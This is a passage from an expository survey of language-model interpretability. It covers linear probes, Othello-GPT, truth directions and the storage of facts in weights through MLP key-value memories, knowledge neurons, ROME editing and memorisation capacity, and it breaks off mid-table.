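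Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish Oasis the band from an oasis in the desert. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The fitted weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0, and the constant is −0.5. At the last word of "My favourite band is Oasis", the activations are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The score is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives the band a probability of 0.82. At the last word of "The camels reached the oasis", the activations are −0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the score is −1.25 and the probability is 0.22.

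The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the researcher adds the weights to the activations from the desert sentence, the new values are 1.0, 1.5 and −0.5, and the score rises to 2.25. The probe now gives the band a probability of 0.90. To find out whether the model would also continue the sentence as if it were about the band, the researcher must run the remaining layers on the altered activations.

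Some researchers use nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks with a hidden layer. These can find more complicated patterns, but they can also compute more of the result themselves instead of finding it in the model's activations.

### What a probe's accuracy can show

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 labels, so that "cat" might get label 37 wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising them word by word.

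A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got about the same share of the real labels, 97.3%, but 92.8% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the other, so the second probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective on the second, so accuracy and selectivity favor different layers as the better representation of parts of speech.

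*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the worry about probes that learn the task. It argues that probing estimates how much information activations hold about a property, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. It also shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. This is a good reason not to equate information with representation, since a printed sentence would then represent its own grammar.

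Recalled facts are a different case. The question "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" does not contain the answer. If a probe trained on other bands picked out the Boardwalk from the activations, the information would probably have come from the model's weights. But the probe might also exploit cues in the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures such cues by training a simple classifier on the input alone, without a language model. Its score is the floor, and the best score that the full input allows is the ceiling. Garg then calculates:

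share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes have predicted the coordinates of places from the activations that their names produced in Llama-2, a 2023 model. For places around the world, predictions based only on combinations of letters in the names scored 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The probe on the largest model scored 0.91, which closes 77% of the gap between 0.61 and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the letter combinations scored 0.33, and probes on two sizes of the model scored 0.22 and 0.36. Those scores are not evidence that the model represents a map of the city, because borough names and street numbers could explain them.

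Information that meets the minimum requirement may still play no part in what the model does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate.

### Harding's three conditions

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding prefers the stricter sense from cognitive science, in which what a system represents helps explain why it succeeds or fails. Harding proposes three conditions for representation in this sense, with a test for each.

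The activations must carry information about the property. To test this, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations, then check whether it predicts correctly on new inputs.

The system must also use the information to perform its task. Researchers can test this by making the information less definite and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If they remove the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something else.

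In this test, the edit should make the predictions of every plausible probe less certain, not just those of one, because nobody knows how the later layers extract information from the activations. The edit should also leave information about other properties intact, which researchers can check with further probes. Harding concedes that no experiment can check every probe and every property, so the evidence is a matter of degree.

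Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, researchers take an input that the system gets wrong, change the activations so that probes give the correct value, and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing them to represent the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

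Yetman leaves misrepresentation out, arguing that it does not explain failure without an account of what the system does with the representation. Someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. This shows that a correct representation can lead to failure, but not that the possibility of misrepresentation is unimportant. If a model names the wrong club, we would want to know whether its activations represented the wrong club or something went wrong later.

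### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as F5 and D6, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers trained a version without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

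Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than linear probes trained on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. The result from the untrained network makes this less likely, because that network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the probe could not recover the board accurately from them.

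Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later removed most of the doubt with a simpler, linear probe. It classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and was correct up to 99.6% of the time. A linear probe for black does worse because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the probe would have to read the same direction in opposite ways on alternate moves.

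Garg's floor for this task came from a classifier that was given who had placed each disc and how long ago, but never changed a disc's colour when it was captured. In the black-and-white version, this classifier got 80% of the squares right and a linear probe got only 74%, so the probe's accuracy was no evidence that the model tracks captured discs. In the mine-and-yours version, the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, recovering 92% of the headroom above the floor, so Othello-GPT clearly meets the information condition.

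To test use, Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the model continue. This resembles patching, except that the new values are computed using the probe instead of copied from another run. If the model uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The researchers counted two kinds of error: illegal moves among the top predictions and legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, so it could not have appeared in the training games. The average still fell, from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

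Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's direction to the activations, as in the camel example. Changing a disc's owner this way led to an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Emptying an occupied square led to an average of 0.02, compared with 2.73.

These edits replace the old information with new, so they are a more demanding test than Harding's test for use, which only makes the information less definite. Harding warns that edits of the kind Li and colleagues made could disturb other properties. The low error counts are somewhat reassuring, because damage to the model's representation of the rest of the board would often have led it to predict illegal moves.

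The experiments also show that the activations can misrepresent the board. After an edit, they represent a different position from the one in the actual game, and the model predicts moves that are legal only in that false position. Harding's test instead corrects a mistake the model makes without an edit, and this model makes few of those. A second version, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games, would suit the test better because its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

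### Later analyses of Othello-GPT

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the model, in which it updates its representation of the board and then uses the board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that this does not always hold, because from about the middle of the game the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The model can therefore use a representation of the board without depending on it for every prediction.

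The training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Vafa and colleagues of a model trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the model could predict a move after one opening but not after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so a model can predict their games well without treating identical boards alike.

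Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games. The total probability it gave to illegal moves rose to about 7% late in the game. This is a stricter measure than the 0.01%, which counts only the model's top prediction. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke. They left causal tests to future work, so their results show that the activations carry information about legality, but not that the model uses it.

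Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding about the board beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples.

### Look-up tables, map users and mapmakers

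Yetman asks whether representations drive the behaviour of language models, or whether models only memorise text and look up likely continuations. On Yetman's account, a system represents a feature if four conditions hold: an internal state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, as when a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A spatial representation explains all these routes together, with no need for a separate reaction to each starting point.

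Yetman argues that representation is the only plausible explanation for some of what language models do, because look-up fails to explain it. Othello-GPT is a good example. A table of remembered games would have no entry for an opening missing from the training data, or for a board that no game can reach. But the argument assumes that look-up and representation are the only plausible explanations, and Othello-GPT may use shortcuts late in the game that are neither a table of games nor a representation of the whole board. Yetman's conclusion is compatible with such shortcuts, because it claims only that representations partly drive the behaviour in some cases.

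Even clear evidence that a system represents one thing tells us little about what else it can learn. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems that have the same map of six places and the same program for finding routes. They give the same answer to every possible question about the map, including new ones. Both then receive reports covering all 15 possible pairs of places, which describe a different set of connections. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the first map could have revealed this difference.

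Wu applies the argument to AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that Othello-GPT is evidence that language models build world models. Training produced the representation of the board by adjusting the weights over millions of games. The trained model, with its weights now fixed, can use that representation, but this does not show that it could work out the board of an unfamiliar game from a list of moves. Wu leaves open whether it could, and says that finding out would take a different experiment.

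### From representing a claim to believing it

A model processing the sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Haçienda" may represent the sentence's content without accepting it as true. The same content could appear in a lie, a question or a novel. To believe the claim, the model would also need an internal state that marks it as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for such a state in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

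- Accuracy: it should mostly mark true claims as true and false claims as false, at least on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together. If it gives "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, from rock bands to arithmetic.
- Use: the model's behaviour should depend on it in the right way.

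Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition, and use corresponds to Harding's use condition. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate condition for misrepresentation redundant here. Their view is understandable, since a state that marks claims as true is wrong whenever it marks a false claim as true.

It is harder to test whether a model uses its supposed beliefs than whether it uses a represented Othello board. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on an edited board, but no such rules determine what a model should write if it believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. That also depends on the model's goals, as in Newell's account. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly say that the high-level algorithm remains opaque. An experimenter can reduce the problem by asking plain questions and checking whether the answers get worse as edits make the supposed beliefs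 less accurate.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They assess language models against five conditions from philosophical theories of representation, including causal influence on behaviour and a structure that mirrors what is represented, and conclude that the models do have internal representations. They consider it an open question whether the models also have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

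### Looking for a truth direction

Several researchers have looked for a single direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. In a 2023 study, Marks and Tegmark averaged a model's activations over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones. The difference is a direction, and the method classifies a new statement as true if its activations lie far enough along it.

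A probe's high accuracy on one kind of statement may be weak evidence that it detects more than wording. Garg found that a classifier that saw only the wording could get 97 to 99% right on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-two", because the numbers in the sentence determine whether it is true. Transfer to another kind of statement is a better test. The table gives Garg's comparison of the wording-only classifier with the published probes on two sizes of Llama-2. Guessing would get 50%.

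| Statements used for training | Statements used for testing | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Locations of cities without "not" | The same with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

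The first two rows are good evidence of uniformity. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers could classify translations as true or false almost perfectly, even though no cue in the wording carried over. The last two rows show that a probe can easily find the wrong direction. A "larger than" statement is true exactly when its first number is larger. A probe that detected this instead of truth would be wrong about every "smaller than" statement, and the probe on the 13B model was wrong about 93% of them.

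Negation causes a similar problem. A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" might detect that the city and the country belong together, as they still do in "Paris is not in France". It would then mark both sentences as true, which violates coherence. This could explain why the probe on the 70B model got only 37% of the negated statements right. Training on both affirmative and negated statements rules out that shortcut. The activations therefore contained the information needed to judge negated statements, so the failure in the third row came from the probe and isn't evidence that the model lacked a truth direction.

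A direction that passes these tests may still not mark what the model believes. Many people have written the same true statements about cities, so a probe could be tracking what people commonly say rather than what is true. Researchers can separate the two by testing popular misconceptions, where common opinion and the truth differ. Garg's figures also concern accuracy and transfer, but to show that the model uses the direction, researchers need to intervene on it and observe what the model does.

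### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect, so if nobody trained one for music venues, no probe will identify the Boardwalk. Newer tools translate activations into ordinary text. In one common design, researchers copy an activation from the model they are studying into a second language model, where it replaces a token in a prompt such as "What is this about?" They train the second model to answer such questions, so it can describe activations that nobody has labeled.

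This flexibility makes Hewitt and Liang's worry more serious, because the translating model, unlike a linear probe, may already have learned a lot about rock bands. If the activation carries only the information that the text is about Oasis, the translating model could add "the Boardwalk" from its own weights. A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that the fact was in the activation.

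Researchers can guard against this by fine-tuning the model under study on an invented fact, such as the debut venue of a band that does not exist. The translating model has never encountered the fact, so it can name the venue only by reading it from the activation or guessing correctly. Researchers can also have a separate model reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A close match shows that the description captured much of the information in the activation, although some details could still be false. To learn whether the model under study uses what the description mentions, researchers still have to edit the activation and see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT.

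## Storage: how and where facts are held in the weights

If a model can name the Boardwalk without being given a document that mentions it, its weights must hold that information or something from which the model can derive it. Researchers disagree about what form this information takes and whether anyone can identify the weights that hold a particular fact.

### An MLP layer as a key-value memory

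Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer does almost the same arithmetic as a memory that looks things up by similarity. The longer list inside the layer usually has about four times as many numbers as the input, and researchers call each of them a neuron. Neuron *i* has a set of incoming weights, its key kᵢ, and a set of outgoing weights, its value vᵢ. Leaving out constants, the layer turns an input *x* into:

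output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The total is high when the input resembles the key. The function *f* suppresses weak matches, and each neuron then adds its value to the output in proportion to how well its key matched.

Geva and colleagues conjectured that keys respond to patterns in the text and that values favour the tokens that tend to come next. The patterns can be shallow rather than factual, such as one they found for a period of time ending with the letter "a".

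A single matrix, or grid of weights, is enough to show how such a memory could hold facts. Suppose Oasis has the key (1, 0), and an invented band, the Lanterns, has the key (0.6, 0.8). The Boardwalk has the value (1, 0), and the Haçienda, where the Lanterns made their debut, has the value (0, 1). To store a pair, we multiply each number in the value by each number in the key, which gives a small grid called an outer product. Adding the grids for the two bands gives this matrix:

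| | First number of the key | Second number of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk | 1 | 0 |
| Haçienda | 0.6 | 0.8 |

We look up Oasis by multiplying each row by the key (1, 0) and adding up the results. The Boardwalk scores 1 and the Haçienda scores 0.6, so the memory returns the right answer. The 0.6 is interference caused by the overlap between the two bands' keys.

Adding another invented band, the Kites, with the key (0.6, −0.8) and a debut at the Haçienda, changes the bottom row to 1.2 and 0. For Oasis, the memory now gives the Boardwalk 1 and the Haçienda 1.2, which is wrong, even though the Oasis entry hasn't changed. It still answers correctly for the other two bands. The bottom row now holds two facts, and each of its numbers combines contributions from both.

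Real models have much longer lists, in which many keys can point in nearly unrelated directions. In an interview with Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the AI researcher Peter Hase gives the example of a network that fits 1,000 features into 784 neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

Nonlinear layers can also reduce interference. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built MLP layers directly from a list of facts, without training. ("Hebbian" is the traditional name for memories made of outer products.) Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, and together the neurons approximately square the overlap between keys. In the example, squaring reduces each overlap of 0.6 to 0.36. When we ask about Oasis, the Haçienda gets 0.36 from each of the other bands, or 0.72 in total, and the Boardwalk again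 has the highest score, with 1.

The number of facts that these layers can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, which is the best rate any design could achieve. Garcia and colleagues set out to explain why trained language models seem to store facts at this rate. They write that earlier theories that gave each fact its own neurons predict a lower rate.

A layer can store a fact that the model around it can't reliably retrieve. Garcia and colleagues measure the gap between the score of the right answer and that of a competing answer, which is 0.28 for Oasis after squaring. They put MLP layers with different gaps into a small transformer. Given an exact key, a layer answered correctly as long as every gap was above zero, but the transformer answered reliably only when the gaps were well above zero, because attention passed the layer a slightly distorted key.

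Garcia and colleagues also prove that nearly any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this kind, built from examples of its own inputs and outputs. Since even an MLP that corrected grammar could be rewritten this way, the theorem does not show that a given layer holds facts about bands.

### Facts in the subject's embedding

If the list of numbers for "Oasis" already contained the band's first venue, its home city and its singer, added together, the MLP layer would only have to pick out the component that answers the question. It would not need to hold any of these facts itself.

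Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found that small models learn to do this. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 facts per subject. When training could adjust the subjects' embeddings, a model could learn all the facts with embeddings of 128 numbers. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, so that the other weights had to hold the facts, the model needed embeddings of 512 numbers.

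They then gave the subjects new random facts by writing these into the embeddings, and left the MLP unchanged. Without retraining, the model got a substantial share of the new facts right. The MLP could not have done this by memorising the old facts, so it must have learned a general method of selection.

The two kinds of storage also produce different errors. When the embeddings were too short to hold everything, about four in five errors gave a correct fact about the right subject but answered a different question, as if a model had named Oasis's home city when asked for the band's first venue. Models with fixed embeddings made this kind of error much less often.

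Ravfogel and colleagues' design, which stores facts in embeddings, uses about as many weights in total as a lookup in the MLP. It moves the information to a part of the model that people seldom think of when they call MLP layers the memory.

It is less clear how far this carries over to full-sized models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, to predict the answer from the activations at the last token of the subject. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. The best layers were usually between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the network. Some of the information was therefore already in the embedding, but the probes could read much more at the best layer. The MLPs in between may have added the extra information,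 or the layers may have made information from the embedding easier to read. The probes cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Ravfogel and colleagues ran causal tests only on the small models.

Attention layers may also hold facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists two main hypotheses: that MLP layers hold the knowledge, and that attention matters more. It also describes work on circuits in which MLP and attention components hold and express a fact together.

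### How many bits the weights can hold

Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely clubs. To find out how many bits a model can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on short biographies made up of synthetic facts, such as a person's birthday. Because they had generated the facts, they could calculate how much information a model had learned. The models could hold about 2 bits per parameter, or weight, even when each weight was stored as an 8-bit number. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

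This figure counts knowledge that the model can use in other tasks, not word-for-word memory. *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), a summary of the work, says that each fact has to appear about 1,000 times in training. With fewer repetitions, the estimates differ greatly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

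Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token from that vocabulary carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. They defined what a model had memorised as:

bits memorised = bits in the data − bits still needed to specify the data with the model's help

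If a string of 64 tokens contains 704 bits of information, and a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, specifying the string still takes 1 bit per token, or 64 bits, so the model has memorised the other 640. As Morris and colleagues added strings to the training data, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight.

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter count different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* calls the first a refinement of the second. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English phrasing and how to connect a name to a birthday in sentences it has not seen, which uses weights but doesn't add to the count of facts. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can use all its capacity to store the strings. This probably explains at least part of the difference.

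The set-up can change the result even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a test modelled on Morris and colleagues' but with random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per weight. All these figures are for particular models after particular training, and better training might raise them. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so capacity does not grow in proportion to the number of bits used to store each weight.

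A model's capacity limits how much of its training text it can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of that text. In their experiments with ordinary text, small models memorised individual passages until they were full, then increasingly learned general patterns. With enough training text, a model was no better at completing passages it had trained on than passages it had never seen. A correct completion is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored a particular passage. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a fact about a famous band, because such a fact appears in many passages.

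The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that each fact has its own neuron. At 2 bits per weight, the ten bits that pick out the Boardwalk need the capacity of only five weights. In a model whose residual stream has 4,000 numbers, a single neuron has 4,000 incoming weights and 4,000 outgoing ones. Using all of them for one fact would waste nearly all of their capacity, so each neuron probably helps store many facts.

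### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a few neurons, usually two to five, express a given fact. They called these knowledge neurons. To find them, they raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly each step affected the probability of the right answer. When they set the chosen neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell, while the probabilities of most other tokens changed little.

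Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". Switching off the second made plural words such as "both" and "several" less probable. It also affected "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron's effect seemed to reflect which words occur together rather than the rule of grammar.

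Switching off these neurons also had little effect on BERT's choices between a correct word and an incorrect one, reversing at most 5.2% of them. In tests on facts cited by Niu and colleagues, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data. The search finds neurons that influence an answer, but if the rest of the network usually gives the same answer without them, they don't store the fact in any strong sense.

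### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching with three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
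3. In the restored runs, they keep the noise but copy some of the saved activations back in, for one position and a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more those activations matter.

In one example, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Across many facts, restoring the output of early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had a large average effect on this probability. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers hold the facts.

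To confirm this, they developed an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory like the one in the Oasis example. The activations that enter the matrix at the last token of the subject are the key. An automatic search finds a value that would make the model give the desired new answer. ROME then adds a single outer product to the matrix, chosen so that the key now produces that value. (A matrix that is one outer product has rank one, hence the name.)

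The edit is easy to follow in the matrix for Oasis and the Lanterns. The Oasis key currently produces 1 for the Boardwalk and 0.6 for the Haçienda, and we want 0 and 1. The difference is −1 and 0.4. Because the Oasis key is (1, 0), the simplest edit adds this difference to the first column:

| | First number of the key | Second number of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk | 0 | 0 |
| Haçienda | 1 | 0.8 |

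The memory now gives the Haçienda as the place where Oasis first played. The Lanterns' scores also changed, from 0.6 and 1 to 0 and 1.24, because their key overlaps with that of Oasis. ROME limits such side effects by using statistics about the keys of many other subjects. Even so, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the edit's simple form can leave a trace that helps identify the edited layer.

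Researchers usually test whether an edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Rome should not change the model's answers about other buildings in Seattle. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of facts in two models, and it was the only method they tried that did well on both rewording and similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J always produced the new answer, but it also made nearly 90% of the answers about similar subjects wrong.

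### Where an edit works

If editing a layer works because the layer holds the fact, edits should work best where causal tracing finds the strongest effect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there.

The strength of a fact's tracing effect was practically unrelated to how well edits to it worked. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, edits were even slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits also worked on many facts that tracing located outside the layers people normally edit.

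ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in success than the choice of layer alone. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

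One possible explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. If a later layer adds 1 in favour of the Boardwalk and an edited earlier layer adds 3 in favour of the Haçienda, the model will name the Haçienda even though the original information is still there. Hase and colleagues summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave it as a hypothesis, partly because later layers depend on the right kind of input from earlier ones.

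This weakens Budding's argument that the success of such edits on reworded questions is evidence of tacit knowledge. Even if the model had originally answered each question from separate weights, a strong new signal at the word "Oasis" would affect every question that contains the word, so the edit itself may have created the common cause.

Causal tracing may still correctly show where activations carry information about the answer during a prompt. Hase and colleagues consider this a different question from where to change the weights, and in practice people can choose where to edit without tracing first. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used ROME at a default layer without causal tracing.

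### What an edit changes

Editing one fact in a language model often fails to change other facts that follow from it, whereas a person who changed a belief would usually revise related beliefs too. Niu and colleagues cite a test by Yao and colleagues in which the university that the software engineer Watts Humphrey attended was changed from Trinity College to Harvard. The edited model should then have said that Humphrey studied in Boston, not Dublin. Across many such cases, edits carried over to simple rewordings about 90% of the time but to consequences only about 50%.

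Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME edits carry over to reversed facts and synonyms. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edits produced the intended answer to the original prompt at least 96% of the time, but much less often when the prompt reversed the fact or used a synonym. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", meaning which words tend to go together, rather than knowledge.

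The toothache is the stronger case, because if the model's belief about who treats toothaches had changed, its belief about who treats tooth pain should have changed too. The reversal is harder to interpret, because a memory may need separate entries for the two directions of a fact. For example, *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani et al., 2026) describes an MLP designed to recover any one of a subject, a relation and an answer from the other two. It uses one set of neurons to find the answer from the subject and another to find the subject from the answer. Editing one set would leave the other unchanged, even though both hold the fact.

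If knowledge has to work in both directions and support inferences, these results show that ROME does not replace one piece of knowledge with another. They are weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact, because training on many documents about a fact and its consequences could well produce something more connected than an edit that optimises the answer to one prompt. Both models that Niu and colleagues edited, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, are also old and small by current standards.

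### Separating memorised text from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the weights by how widely a model uses them, rather than looking for one fact at a time. They split the matrices of MLP layers into components, each an outer product, and estimated the curvature of each one. Curvature here means how sharply the model's prediction error would rise, averaged over a large sample of text, if the weights changed slightly in that component's direction. A component that helps with nearly every sentence has high average curvature, while one needed to recite a particular passage has low average curvature because it hardly affects anything else, though it may matter a great deal for that passage.

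They then removed the components with the lowest curvature from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. The model had been able to recite 99.9% of a set of memorised passages, and this fell to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, compared with 60% after an earlier method that needs examples of what the model should forget.

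Other abilities declined by very different amounts. The table shows the share of its original score that the edited model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The most useful result here is that the edited model did worse on factual questions from memory but could still understand a question and find the answer in the relevant Wikipedia page. Some of the questions were the same in both conditions. A general loss of ability therefore cannot explain the worse performance from memory, so the missing components must have helped the model hold facts or recall them.

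Facts still survived much better than memorised passages. A model can learn a fact from many differently worded sentences, which may spread it over more widely used components. Common facts also seem to survive better than rare ones. Accuracy barely changed for the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies, the rarest kind of fact tested.

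The results for mathematics show that the division is not simply between memory and reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums or a precise method of calculation that few other tasks use, and Merullo and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish these explanations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. They do not claim to have erased the memories completely, since further training might bring them back.

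### What "stored here" can mean

The claim that a fact is stored in a certain part of a model can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

| Meaning | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| These weights are necessary for the answer | Remove them and see whether the model loses it | Other weights may hold a second copy, or the model may need these weights for every answer |
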